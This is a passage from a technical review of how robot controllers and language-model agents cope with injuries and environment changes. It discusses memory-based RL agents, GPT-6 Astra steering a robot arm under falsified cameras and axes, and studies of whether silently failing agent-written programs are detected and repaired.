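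The scores are better evidence. After a failure at step 100, the recurrent agent scored 57.9 points more than the baseline, and the memoryless agent scored 54.2 points more, or 94 percent of that gain. The oracle beat the memoryless agent by 14.5 points, so knowing which thrusters had failed helped considerably. The recurrent agent's memory gave it a 3.7-point lead over the memoryless agent, about a quarter of the oracle's lead.

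Even the 3.7-point difference is uncertain. For failures present from the start, the published scores are 70.2 ± 1.0 and 66.4 ± 2.9, whose ranges overlap slightly.

The value of knowing about the damage also depends on the kind of failure. These are the success rates, in percent, when four thrusters fail in the same way:

| | Weakened | Jammed open | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 98.8 | 84.8 | 80.1 |
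| Recurrent agent | 96.2 | 72.7 | 52.2 |
| History-buffer agent | 93.2 | 67.3 | 44.3 |

With weakened thrusters, the recurrent agent is only 2.6 points behind the oracle, so even a perfect memory could add little. With dead thrusters, the gap is 27.9 points. An experimenter who wants to test memory should run the oracle first and choose injuries for which the oracle has a clear lead.

### Injuries that no memoryless rule can handle

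A memoryless agent can often compensate for a fault without identifying it. If a dead thruster lets the platform drift left, the position and velocity in the next observation reveal the drift, and the agent's ordinary response is to push right. The seven other thrusters and the reaction wheel may be enough to do that.

For some faults, this is impossible. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very small example. A system has a single number x as its state, and the controller adds a correction u at each step:

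xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ

The value of a is either 1.1 or −1.1, and the controller is not told which. Without control, x grows in magnitude by 10 percent per step in both cases, but with a = −1.1 it also changes sign each time. A memoryless linear rule, u = kx, makes x shrink only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 when a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a = −1.1, so no single k works for both.

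With one step of memory, the rule uₜ = −0.21 xₜ₋₁ works for both systems, because the previous state shows which system is being controlled. The correction pushes against the current state if x has kept its sign, and in the same direction as the current state if x has changed sign, as the other system needs. In both cases x soon shrinks by about 15 percent per step.

If an injury changed a from 1.1 to −1.1 mid-run, every memoryless linear controller would fail before or after the injury, but a controller with memory could handle both values. For a platform, the nearest equivalent might be a thruster with reversed controls, which was not among the three failures. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) also concludes from theory that memory matters when an agent trains under varied conditions.

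But memory can help for reasons unrelated to faults. In the Kyon experiments by Gravina and colleagues, most of the gain came from adding one past observation. Kyon's actor receives joint angles but not joint velocities, and two successive angles are enough to estimate a velocity, which would help a healthy robot too. The platform's observations already include its velocity, which may be one reason memory added so little.

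### Robust or adaptive?

Castan and Olivares-Mendez say their agents, including the memoryless one, perform "online adaptation". By the definitions used here, the memoryless agent is robust rather than adaptive, because a failure changes the situations it meets but not its rule for responding to them. They conclude something similar, attributing the fault tolerance to the trained weights rather than to an estimate made during the run.

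There is a good case for the wider usage of "adaptation". After a failure, the memoryless agent issues different commands and usually reaches its goal, which is what an engineer wants. Its current observation is also evidence gathered after the injury. If a combination of position and velocity occurs only when a particular thruster is dead, a memoryless network can learn a special response to it. It may seem arbitrary to call this response robustness but call one based on two observations adaptation.

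Still, an experimenter can test this distinction by choosing an observation that occurs in both healthy and injured runs and giving it to the agent after each kind of history. A memoryless agent must respond the same way both times, while an agent that adapts in the narrower sense can respond differently. The recurrent agent might pass this test. Its few extra points may be a sign of adaptation, but the success rates alone aren't enough to establish that.

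Researchers use the word "robust" in different ways. In *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots*, Hamamatsu, Remmas and colleagues (2025) use "robust policy" for a controller that brings a robot to the surface without identifying its failed actuators. Peng and colleagues contrast the robust strategies of networks without memory with the ability to adapt that memory gives a network.

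### The agents had practised these failures

Every fault-tolerant agent in the thruster study had trained with weakened, dead and jammed thrusters, so the results do not extend to kinds of failure left out of training. The memoryless agent may have learned habits that suit only these three failures, such as never relying heavily on one thruster, and the recurrent agent may have learned to recognise these failures.

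Both agents had the same practice, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison between them, but it may have reduced the difference. Training can adjust a memoryless agent's weights so that it tolerates familiar failures, but with an unfamiliar failure, the agent might have to find out during the run what had changed. Memory could then help by more than 3.7 points, or it could mislead the agent and make its performance worse.

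To find out, experimenters could train both agents without jammed thrusters and then jam some at step 100. They would also have to keep jamming out of the critic's training, because the critic shapes the actor's behavior. An oracle trained without jamming would not be a reliable upper limit, since it would receive a description it had never learned to use.

### A student project in which memory helped

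In 2026, a student in a Stanford reinforcement-learning course got a very different result with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's joints wear out from its movements and the forces of walking. Once a joint wears out, its motor drops to half or a tenth of its strength, depending on the run. In a third of the training runs, nothing fails.

One agent had a *history encoder*, a recurrent network that turns the last 16 observations and actions into a code of 32 numbers. The control agent received only the current observation. Both agents trained on the same mix of damage, and neither had a privileged critic. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal within 500 steps, with 100 runs per condition.

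| | Memoryless agent | Agent with history encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 83 | 82 |
| Motors at half strength | 75 | 87 |
| Motors at a tenth | 70 | 86 |

For the severe damage, the difference in differences, D, is (86 − 82) − (70 − 83), or +17. The healthy scores are nearly equal and well below 100, so a ceiling effect is not hiding an advantage in the healthy condition. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error of D is about 8 points, but this doesn't include variation between rounds of training.

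The student also reports a recovery fraction of 1.23:

(86 − 70) / (83 − 70) = 1.23

Unlike the recovery fraction used elsewhere in this reference, this one combines scores from two agents. It divides the encoder's advantage under severe damage by the memoryless agent's loss. It exceeds 1 because the damaged agent with the encoder scored 86, slightly more than the healthy memoryless agent's 83. This does not mean that the encoder restored more than the damage took away, because the agent with the encoder scored 82 when healthy and so shows no loss to recover from. Its apparent gain of three or four points is well within the noise.

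The matching has two problems. The damage depends on how each robot moves, so an agent that walks more gently would be injured later. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to impose the same damage on both at the same step. The encoder version is also larger and takes in 621 numbers per step, compared with 29 for the other version. The student points out that the comparison lacks a non-recurrent network reading the same 16 steps, which would show whether recurrence matters or just access to the past.

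Castan and Olivares-Mendez conclude that "recurrence alone cannot achieve fault tolerance", but the student's recurrent encoder worked without a privileged critic. The two projects used different learning algorithms, robots and injuries, so it isn't clear which difference matters, but the conclusion does not hold for every robot. The student's memoryless control also lacked the privileged critic that made the platform's memoryless control so strong, which may explain part of the 17 points.

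### Removing the encoder in two ways

The best-known design of this kind is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues developed for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot (*RMA*, 2021). It popularised history encoders for walking robots, although the basic idea is older. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier module by Yu and colleagues that predicts properties such as mass and friction from past states and actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents Rapid Motor Adaptation as combining that idea with more varied training.

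In training, a controller first learns to walk in simulation using a code of eight numbers that summarises the true conditions, including load, friction and motor strength. An encoder then learns to estimate this code from the last half second of states and actions. The finished robot uses the encoder's estimate instead of the true code.

Kumar and colleagues tested the design in simulation while conditions changed at random moments, with three training runs and 1,000 test runs for each. These changes were mostly milder than a failed thruster, since motor strength never fell below 88 percent.

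| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Controller given the true code | 76.2% |
| Full system | 73.5% |
| Trained without a code | 62.4% |
| Encoder switched off after training | 52.1% |

The controller with the encoder beat the controller trained without a code by 11.1 points and the one whose encoder the researchers switched off by 21.4. As with Phua's self-model, part of the larger gap may come from suddenly removing an input that the controller had learned to use. Castan and Olivares-Mendez used the fairer control, an agent trained without memory from the beginning. Compared with that kind of control, the history encoder provided 80 percent of the benefit of knowing the true conditions, while the platform's memory provided about a quarter.

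OpenAI's researchers erased the recurrent controller's memory in the middle of a run and changed nothing else, so they didn't have to train a second agent without memory. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the time to flip the cube before the erasure had fallen by about 1.6 seconds from the first flip, to roughly four seconds. It jumped after the erasure, then fell again as the controller gathered new evidence. Because the hand was intact, this shows that the memory was useful but not that it helps with an injury.

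When the researchers disabled a random joint after the tenth flip, the failure rate rose sharply and then declined. They attributed the decline to learning, but selection could explain some of it. Hands with the most harmful breaks drop the cube early and leave the sample, so the remaining hands are easier to control. The researchers guarded against this in their timing results by counting only trials that reached 50 flips, but they could not apply that filter to failures. A better control would erase the memory after every flip once the joint has broken. If the failure rate still declined, memory would not be the reason.

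### Reading the damage from internal states

If an agent's internal state contains information about the injury, that supports the claim that the agent has inferred something. Researchers test for this information with a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict the damage from the numbers that make up the internal state.

In the Stanford project, a probe using the encoder's code correctly classified a robot's run as healthy, mildly damaged or severely damaged 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent for a probe using the current observation and 33.3 percent for guessing. When the task was only to detect damage, both probes scored 86.7 percent. A single observation was therefore as informative as the history about whether the robot was damaged, but less informative about how severely.

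A further probe identified the damaged joints with 95.5 percent accuracy per joint. The 20.8 percent baseline given for comparison cannot be the same kind of score, because always choosing the more common answer for each joint would be right at least half the time. The joints also wear out in a fairly regular order, the ankles after about 38 steps and the hips after about 59. A representation that recorded only severity and elapsed time could therefore predict much of the pattern without identifying any joint. Damaging one randomly chosen joint at a random time would remove that shortcut.

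The test data matter too. The student divided 6,247 time steps into training and test sets, so neighbouring moments from one run may have ended up in both. OpenAI's researchers tested their probes on newly generated environments. At the beginning of a run, the probes were barely better than chance at telling whether the cube was larger than average, but their accuracy soon rose above 80 percent. Their accuracy for the cube's mass stayed between 50 and 60 percent.

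A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. An experimenter could test this by recording the encoder's code in a healthy run and feeding it to the controller of a damaged robot. If the robot returns to its healthy gait and fails, the code was guiding the compensation. A code from a robot with a different damaged joint should make the robot compensate in the wrong way.

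A failed probe is only weak evidence that an agent has not registered its injury, because the most useful internal state may not explicitly identify the damage. When Castan and Olivares-Mendez trained a version of their history-buffer agent to produce a readable estimate of the damage, its success rate fell by 11 points. Kumar and colleagues got a similar result when they made their encoder predict the physical conditions themselves. The success rate was 56.5 percent, lower than that of the controller with no code.

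## A language model steering a robot arm with falsified cameras and axes

A language model controlling a robot can keep much of its memory as text, in a growing transcript of sensor readings, commands and results, whereas the recurrent agents in the thruster study kept theirs as numbers inside a network. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in such a system, falsifying the cameras and controls in six ways. The model completed some tasks under every falsification, and in one episode it wrote that it had confused forward and backward. Its weights stayed fixed, so any adaptation had to rely on evidence in the transcript or the current observation.

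### Six perturbations of one task

RoboDojo is a simulation benchmark with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-6 Astra for any of these tasks, yet it completed 22.5 percent of 2,100 episodes and ranked above all 40 robot controllers on the public leaderboard.

At each turn, the model receives pictures from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, along with the positions of both grippers. It replies with a target for one or both grippers and a short note giving its reason. Conventional software plans the movement. The next observation includes an arrival check, the distance between the target and where the gripper ended up. All the text stays in the transcript, but only the two latest observations keep their pictures. Each episode allows at most 100 calls to the model. The simulator also has a step limit, which long movements use up faster.

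The perturbation tests used a task called General Pickup, in which the robot has to find a named object among several and lift it at least 10 centimetres. The researchers ran one episode per perturbation on each of eight layouts and did not tell the model what they had changed.

| Perturbation | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 63.1–100% |
| All images flipped top to bottom | 8 of 8 | 63.1–100% |
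| All images mirrored left to right | 6 of 8 | 34.9–96.8% |
| Head camera removed | 6 of 8 | 34.9–96.8% |
| Only the right wrist camera left | 3 of 8 | 8.5–75.5% |
| Every movement displaced at random, by 10 cm on average | 3 of 8 | 8.5–75.5% |
| All three coordinate axes negated | 4 of 8 | 15.7–84.3% |

The intervals, which are not in the paper, show how little eight episodes can establish. For 8 of 8, the lower end is the success rate p at which eight successes in a row have a 2.5 percent chance, so p⁸ = 0.025 and p is 63.1 percent. For 3 of 8, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes have a 2.5 percent chance, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer do. The same method gives the interval for 4 of 8. These counts don't support ranking the last three perturbations by difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues warn against it.

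Every perturbation was active from the first turn, so the agent never went from working normally to being impaired within an episode. The same was true of the Hebbian networks that started on a damaged leg. The results are only successes and failures, so there is no recovery curve. The question is therefore whether the model found out during the episode that something was wrong and acted on it.

### A baseline of solved layouts

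In the official evaluation, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42 of 50 General Pickup layouts. For the perturbation tests, the researchers used eight layouts that it had solved. This makes sense because an injury cannot lower the score on a layout where the healthy agent fails. But it also guarantees a perfect baseline, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and some of those eight successes may have been lucky.

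If the model had an 84 percent chance of success on every layout, which matches 42 out of 50, an uninjured repeat of the eight episodes would produce eight successes 25 percent of the time and six or fewer 37 percent of the time. If the model instead solved the same 42 layouts every time, a repeat would always produce eight successes. The truth is probably between these extremes.

Other studies suggest that single episodes are unreliable. *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on five General Pickup layouts with an uninjured robot and a different control program. The model succeeded on four layouts when it had to replan after every five actions, and on all five when a second program could let it continue with its existing plan. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of the 42 RoboDojo tasks on four layouts each because results on those tasks varied so much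 between layouts.

The selection matters most for the milder perturbations. If the true baseline is 84 percent, 6 successes out of 8 would not be unusual, so the mirrored images and the missing head camera may have done no harm. But three or fewer successes would occur only 0.4 percent of the time, and four or fewer 2.7 percent, so the other three perturbations probably did make the task harder. These results don't explain how the model still succeeded some of the time.

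### An episode with negated axes

In layout 0, the model had to pick up a pair of scissors while the signs of all three target coordinates were reversed. At the fourth call, it wrote that the scissors were ahead and slightly to the right, and asked for the right gripper to move to 0.38 on the forward-backward axis, but the gripper moved the wrong way. At the fifth call, the model wrote that the wrist camera now showed the near edge of the table, concluded that "the forward/back estimate was reversed", and asked for 0.02 instead.

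The planning software rejected that target as unreachable, so the correction did not work at first. By the twelfth call, the model was aiming for 0.025 and making small sideways adjustments over the hinge. It then closed the gripper, lifted the scissors a few millimetres to check its grip, and completed the task at call 19.

Zhang and colleagues state that success alone cannot distinguish adaptation from existing robustness or repeated attempts. They describe episodes like this one as "preliminary evidence of within-episode adaptation" and do not claim that the model worked out the whole change to the axes. They also left one success out of the table because that run's prompt included extra advice about using both hands.

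### A leak through the tool description

The description of the movement tool lists the permitted range of each coordinate. Height normally runs from 0.7 to 1.565 metres. When the researchers negated the axes, the listed height range became −1.565 to −0.7, and the other two ranges changed as well. Before it moved the arm, the model could therefore read that every permitted height was negative.

This counts as an information leak here because the new ranges came from a rewritten description rather than from the arm's movement. Zhang and colleagues disclose the leak and accept that it limits any claim that the model discovered an unannounced change.

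Its effect is visible in the scissors episode. At the fourth call, before the note about the reversed estimate, the model was already asking for a height of −1.07. The tool would have refused any positive height, so the model did not have to discover from the arm's movement that this axis was negative. Its sideways target at that point was −0.40, about a centimetre from the −0.389 that it used at call 12. Of the three axes, only the forward-backward one clearly needed a large correction after a movement went wrong. (The sideways direction might have been settled in the first three calls, which the paper does not reproduce.)

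The position readings, which normally use the same coordinates as the targets, may have been a second source. If the researchers negated the readings too, the first observation already contained a negative height, and the model was working in an unfamiliar but consistent coordinate system.

A small change would close the leak. Instead of reversing the sign, the software could reflect each target about the middle of its permitted range. For height, this means:

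executed height = 2.265 − requested height

A request for 1.0 metres would send the gripper to 1.265 metres, and a request for the lowest permitted height would send it to the highest. The permitted range doesn't change, so the tool description can stay the same. The position readings should stay accurate. The model could then learn about the reversal only from the pictures, the readings and the arrival check, all of which existed before the injury.

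When the researchers removed a camera, they added no message saying so, but a missing picture is hard to overlook. In an extra run with more time, the model wrote that only the right wrist camera was available. It then used the right arm to look around and picked up a corkscrew with the left. This doesn't show that the model invented the workaround, because the system prompt already advised using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area, as Zhang and colleagues note.

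### What a written correction adds

Most agents described so far left no readable account of what they were doing. The language model's notes can show when it changed its plan and which observation it connected with the change, which a successful result alone would not show. In its note from the scissors episode, the model referred to the wrist camera and identified one direction as wrong, and the target it gave with the note moved the other way.

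The model has to attach a note explaining every movement, so its notes will contain explanations whether or not they describe what caused the movement. The tool's format puts the target before the note. If the model filled in the fields in that order, it wrote the explanation after the new target, although it may have reasoned about both beforehand.

The wording is also ambiguous. The model wrote that its *estimate* was reversed, which it might also write after misjudging a distance with an uninjured arm. To tell whether the note reflects the injury, an experimenter would have to count similar notes in injured and uninjured episodes, preferably without knowing which were which. If the model often corrects itself this way with an uninjured arm, the note is evidence of ordinary visual feedback.

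A better test would have the robot fetch a second object from another part of the table after lifting the scissors. A model that had learned that forward and backward were reversed should choose the right direction on its first move, whereas one that had only corrected its position by looking would probably make the same mistake again.

Notes can also be wrong about the physical world. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes an episode in which the model took the overlap between a mug's handle and a peg in one camera view as proof that the mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table. The researchers should therefore compare a note with the simulator's record before counting it as a correct diagnosis.

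Notes stay in the transcript, but pictures drop out after two observations. A few calls later, the model could no longer see the picture of the table edge but could still read the sentence about it. The note may therefore have helped with the recovery as well as documenting it. Researchers could test this by copying an episode just after such a note, deleting the sentence from one copy, and continuing both. If the model starts moving the wrong way again in that copy, the sentence was helping it recover. If nothing changes, the positions and arrival checks in the transcript may have been enough.

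### The missing controls

The natural feature to test is the interaction history, meaning the transcript and the earlier pictures. Zhang and colleagues did not run a version without it and acknowledge that their results do not show whether the corrections depend on it. Such a control would give the same model only the instructions and the current observation at each call. Because the arrival check contains information about the previous movement, running the control both with and without the check would show how much it contributes.

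Removing the history would probably make an uninjured robot perform worse too. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's score on RoboDojo from 29.7 to 34.7 by running each episode as one continuous session and keeping every picture. They credit the gain to the two changes together, and no robot in their study was injured. The history-free version therefore also needs to be run on an uninjured robot.

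Another control would replace the model's own history with one from another episode. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing the same trained model with matched, mismatched and absent context. For the negated axes, the replacement history could come from a robot with the same injury in a different layout, or from an uninjured robot. If the model learns from its history how the axes behave, the injured robot's history should help it choose the right direction from the start, and the uninjured robot's history should mislead it.

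But borrowed text may do harm for other reasons. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model a demonstration with images from another layout, 48 of 340 uninjured episodes changed from success to failure and 31 changed from failure to success. They suggest that the model may have copied positions that did not fit the new scene. It is therefore fairest to compare the two borrowed histories with each other, since both come from the wrong layout.

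The versions also need the same number of calls, because a robot that keeps trying may succeed without learning anything. This is clearest with the random displacement, which changes with every movement, so past errors do not predict the next one. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of landing close enough, the chance of at least one success would be 40 percent in ten attempts and 64 percent in twenty.

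The experimenter should match steps as well as calls. Three of the failures that Zhang and colleagues list ended after 18, 22 and 25 of the 100 permitted calls, so something other than the call limit stopped them. One of these, the search for the corkscrew, succeeded after 38 calls in the extra run, which had higher limits on both calls and simulator steps. That was within the original call limit, so the additional steps or luck must have made the difference. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that allowing up to ten times as many action steps roughly tripled the success rate on RoboDojo, again with no injury.

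Finally, the baseline needs new unperturbed runs. The researchers could keep their eight layouts if they ran each one several more times without a perturbation and used only those runs as the baseline. Testing all 50 layouts would avoid the selection and give much narrower intervals. For example, a result of 25 out of 50 has an exact interval of 35.5 to 64.5 percent, less than half as wide as the interval for 4 out of 8.

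None of these controls can show whether GPT-6 Astra's training included similar problems. Its training data probably include many descriptions of mirrored images and reversed controls, and Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out that they also include material about the benchmark itself. An experimenter cannot keep an injury out of the training data of a model that somebody else has already trained. The best substitute may be an arbitrary rule chosen after the model's release, such as rotating the horizontal axes by 37 degrees.

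## Programs that fail silently although their authors could repair them

In the robot-arm tests, the language model received a new observation at every turn, so it could detect the arm moving the wrong way. A model can also write a program once and leave it to run alone, which is much faster than calling the model before every action. If a change in the program's environment then stops it from working, the model receives no information about the failure unless something calls it again.

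Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured separately whether a failing program raised an alarm and whether the model that wrote it could repair it. Their study therefore tests the decision that help is needed, whereas the experiments with the Cornell robot, the six-legged robots and the soft wrist started after someone or something had made that decision.

### What a program checks while it runs

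The coding agent Codex wrote the programs for the main experiments, and six other models repeated parts of the study. The tasks were of five kinds. In Seaquest, an arcade game, the program steers a submarine to rescue divers before its oxygen runs out. In Kangaroo, another arcade game, the program climbs through levels, and in Craftax it has to survive in an open world. In service autoscaling, it adds and removes servers so that a simulated service meets its targets. In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from simulated versions of apps such as Venmo and Spotify.

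The agent improved each program by running it, studying its failures and revising the code. It kept a new version only if that version did the task better.

Some of the program formats also required the agent to list the assumptions its rules relied on. Each assumption has a check that runs at every step and returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict. An assumption counts as broken and raises an alarm once its check has contradicted it at least three times and more often than it has confirmed it. In AppWorld, one contradiction is enough. The quality of the checks did not affect which version was chosen.

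One Codex program for Seaquest contained the assumption "Overlapping a visible diver adds one carried diver while below capacity." The check for this assumption can pass or fail only when the submarine touches the diver it is pursuing. Cao and colleagues then ran the program in a version of the game where nearby divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never touched a diver again, so the check never passed or failed. Steering, firing and oxygen worked as before, so the program's other assumptions still held. The program went from 3.6 rescues per episode to none and raised no alarm in any of ten episodes.

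### Injuries written blind

Each change alters a rule that a program may rely on, so it counts as an injury here. One makes the submarine's torpedoes destroy divers, and another swaps the sender and receiver in Venmo's transaction lists. Isolated Codex sessions wrote 72 of the 81 changes. These sessions were given the environment's code and a description of the task, but had no access to the programs or their results.

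DARPA, the US defence research agency, had taken a similar precaution in its SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, explain that designers had often evaluated their own agents, so the changes they tested were not truly unanticipated. SAIL-ON put a firewall between designers and evaluators. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), for example, an independent team wrote secret rule changes for Monopoly, and the agent detected 73.8 percent of them. The undetected changes stayed secret afterwards so that the designers could not tailor the agent to them.

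Holder and colleagues acknowledge that such secrecy makes results hard for reviewers to verify. Cao and colleagues instead publish every change, along with the number of Codex programs that failed under it. Their blinding has another weakness, because the same model wrote both the blind changes and the main set of programs. Separate sessions of one model may produce the same ideas, in which case the changes would tend to affect rules that the checks already cover, and the published miss rates would be too low. In Seaquest, the checks missed 59 percent of the failures under the blind changes and 39 percent under the nine changes that the researchers wrote themselves.

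### Proof that recovery is possible

If a change makes a task impossible, failure to recover is not evidence against the agent. Cao and colleagues therefore kept a change only if a reference solution or independent successful runs showed that the task was still possible.

The researchers tested repair in Seaquest on a second set of eight changes, and excluded one as infeasible before any repair session because no frozen program completed a rescue under it in any episode. Under that change, sharks ate any uncollected diver close to them at the same depth. But an injury is supposed to make frozen programs fail, so their failure is weak evidence that a repaired program would fail too. If the excluded change were counted as 40 failures that Codex could not repair, the share of Seaquest failures that raised no alarm and that Codex then repaired would fall from 64 to 47 percent. If all 40 programs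 had failed without an alarm and Codex had repaired every one, the share would rise to 74 percent. A few repair sessions under the excluded change would have narrowed this range.

A change can also be impossible to detect. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) gives the example of an altered object that looks normal and is out of the agent's reach. Missing such a change is not a fault in the agent. In the study by Cao and colleagues, every detector works from the same recorded episodes, so if one detector's alarm separates failing episodes from normal ones, the evidence was available to the others too.

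### Detection and repair measured on the same failures

The researchers froze each program and ran it for ten episodes under each change. If J⁰ is its average score in the original environment and J⁻ its average score under the change, the program fails when:

J⁻ < ½ J⁰

No Seaquest program fell below this threshold by chance between two sets of unchanged episodes, and thresholds of 0.3 or 0.7 gave similar results.

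A detector misses a failure if it raises an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes. The agent that wrote the program then gets one repair session for every failure, whether or not there was an alarm. It can run the program in the changed environment and revise it, but receives no description of the change. The repair succeeds if the revised program scores at least half of J⁰. The share of failures that a detector misses and the agent then repairs is:

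G = (1/N) Σ (1 − dᵤ) rᵤ

Here N is the number of failures, dᵤ is 1 if the detector caught failure u and 0 otherwise, and rᵤ is 1 if the agent repaired that failure and 0 otherwise. Only failures that the detector missed and the agent repaired add to the sum.

Measuring G requires testing the detector and the agent on the same failures, because G can't be calculated from their separate averages. If a detector misses half of all failures and the agent repairs half, the share that is both missed and repaired could be anything from none to half.

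### Misses and needless alarms

Cao and colleagues compared the programs' own checks with three external detectors. The *outcome rule* raises an alarm when the number of successes, such as rescues, in an episode falls below half of the program's usual average. The *general monitor* learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary episodes and raises an alarm when a program falls outside them. The agent writes the third detector, the *requested monitor*, when the researchers ask for one after it has finished improving the program. Across all 40 Seaquest programs, with or without checks, the requested monitors missed 25 percent of the failures and raised an alarm in 8 percent of the cases where a program kept working despite a change.

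For Codex programs that contain checks, the table compares those checks with the first two outside detectors. The first figure is the percentage of failures that the detector missed. The figure in brackets is the percentage of needless alarms, meaning alarms on programs that kept working despite a change.

| | Failures | Own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52 (23) | 7 (11) | 5 (69) |
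| Kangaroo | 22 | 55 (8) | 9 (0) | 18 (58) |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64 (13) | 8 (0) | 0 (52) |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89 (0) | Not available | 61 (40) |
| Craftax | 8 | 0 (32) | 25 (7) | 0 (100) |

The checks missed at least half of the failures everywhere except in Craftax, where they caught all eight. The uncertainty is large because a few changes caused many of the failures. In Seaquest, five of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures across programs with and without checks. When the researchers pooled all the author models and allowed for this clustering, only AppWorld's 95 percent interval for the share missed was entirely above one half.

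*NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tasks, points out that detection is trivial when an agent can see that its usual solution no longer works. The outcome rule relies on this. Failure is defined as a drop below half of normal, and the rule applies nearly the same test, so it could hardly have missed many failures. The checks are still at fault, since the agent could have written such a rule itself. But the outcome rule cannot work in AppWorld, where a program has no way to check whether its report is correct.

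The general monitor detects harmless changes as well as harmful ones. It raised an alarm for 69 percent of the Seaquest programs that were still working and, in Craftax, on 68 percent of days with no change at all. In the Monopoly study, the agent's win rate did not always fall when it missed a rule change, so some of those misses may have been harmless. Detectors therefore need separate scores for harmful changes, harmless changes and sham runs.

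### Repair after a call

When Cao and colleagues called Codex without telling it about the change, it repaired 69 of 77 silent failures in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. Averaged over all 107 Seaquest failures, the programs kept 5 percent of their original performance before repair and 81 percent afterwards. With 5 percent as the low point, the recovery fraction is 80 percent.

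These counts include programs whose format had no checks, so they could never have raised an alarm. By the study's published totals, such programs account for 46 of the 77 silent failures in Seaquest, 21 of the 37 in service autoscaling and 30 of the 55 in AppWorld. Including them doesn't matter for measuring Codex's ability to repair, but it makes the checks seem to fail more often than they did. With them, G is 64, 80 and 95 percent in the three domains. Among programs with checks, it is 48, 64 and 89 percent, which is the fairer measure of how much a better alarm could have saved.

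Failures that the checks missed were no harder to repair than those they caught. Codex repaired 90 percent of the silent failures and the same share, 27 of 30, of the Seaquest failures that had raised an alarm.

A repair session also gives Codex more time to improve the program, so Cao and colleagues ran sham calls in unchanged Seaquest. Scores rose on average to 1.15 times their earlier level, though four of the 40 programs fell below 0.9 times theirs. This gain is far too small to explain a rise from 5 to 81 percent.

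Repair success depended on the model. In service autoscaling, Qwen3.8-27B repaired enough of the missed failures for G to reach 65 percent, but G reached only 10 percent for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 9 percent for gemma-4-31B because most of their repairs failed. In AppWorld, G reached 69 percent for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 77 percent for gemma-4-31B. The open models also did more damage than Codex. Between a fifth and a quarter of their AppWorld repairs left the program with less than half of its original performance in the unchanged environment, compared with one of Codex's 58 repairs.

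### The call is information

Codex received no description of the change, but the call was a sign that the program needed attention. In Seaquest and AppWorld, when the environment had changed, the researchers called Codex only if the program had failed. An agent that assumed from every call that something was wrong would have been right except in the sham calls.

The researchers varied the message that came with the call. The performance kept differed by only 0.01 between a one-bit alert and a full report from the general monitor, and sessions with neither did about as well. So the message adds little once the agent is at work. But every version of the experiment included a call, so the comparison can't show how much the call itself contributed.

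The call also gives the agent time, tools and access to the changed environment. Without it, Codex is never run on the failing program. Under the definition used here, a failure counts as announced if an experimenter calls the agent because of it. The 69 repairs out of 77 therefore show what Codex can do with help. Recovery would be unaided only if the system's own alarm started the session.

An experimenter can remove part of this information by calling the agent equally often, and with the same words, for healthy and failing programs. The call would then give the agent a chance to make repairs without indicating that anything was wrong. A good agent should repair the failing programs and leave the healthy ones unchanged. The 40 sham calls are a start, but they were a separate test, and the agent would have to expect both kinds of call.

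*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) describes the SAIL-ON evaluation, in which a program had to recognise what a person at home was doing. The program learned whether its answers were correct only after it reported that something had changed. A program that was slow to detect the change therefore had less feedback to learn from, and its poor performance afterwards could come from slow detection or from poor learning. Giving all versions the feedback at the same moment would separate these two causes.

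Asking an agent whether its environment has changed can itself prompt it to look for a change. When Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled recordings and asked whether the game had changed, it answered yes for all 120 episodes from failing Seaquest programs and for none of the 80 unchanged ones. Codex was clearly using the evidence, but it looked for a change because it was asked. Another model, GLM-5.2, had to answer the same question every day after reading a summary of that day's data in service autoscaling. In 57 percent of deployments, it reported a change before there was one.

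### Noticing a fault and finishing the task

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) separated the two stages in agents that were present throughout. Six language models worked through 24 tasks in simulated apps and other services. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call went wrong. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter or returned a plausible but false value.

The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8 percent of those with a false value. They also did so in 26.8 percent of trials where nothing had gone wrong, so the 58.8 percent overstates how well they detected false values. Kraishan judged detection from what the models wrote, so a model that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

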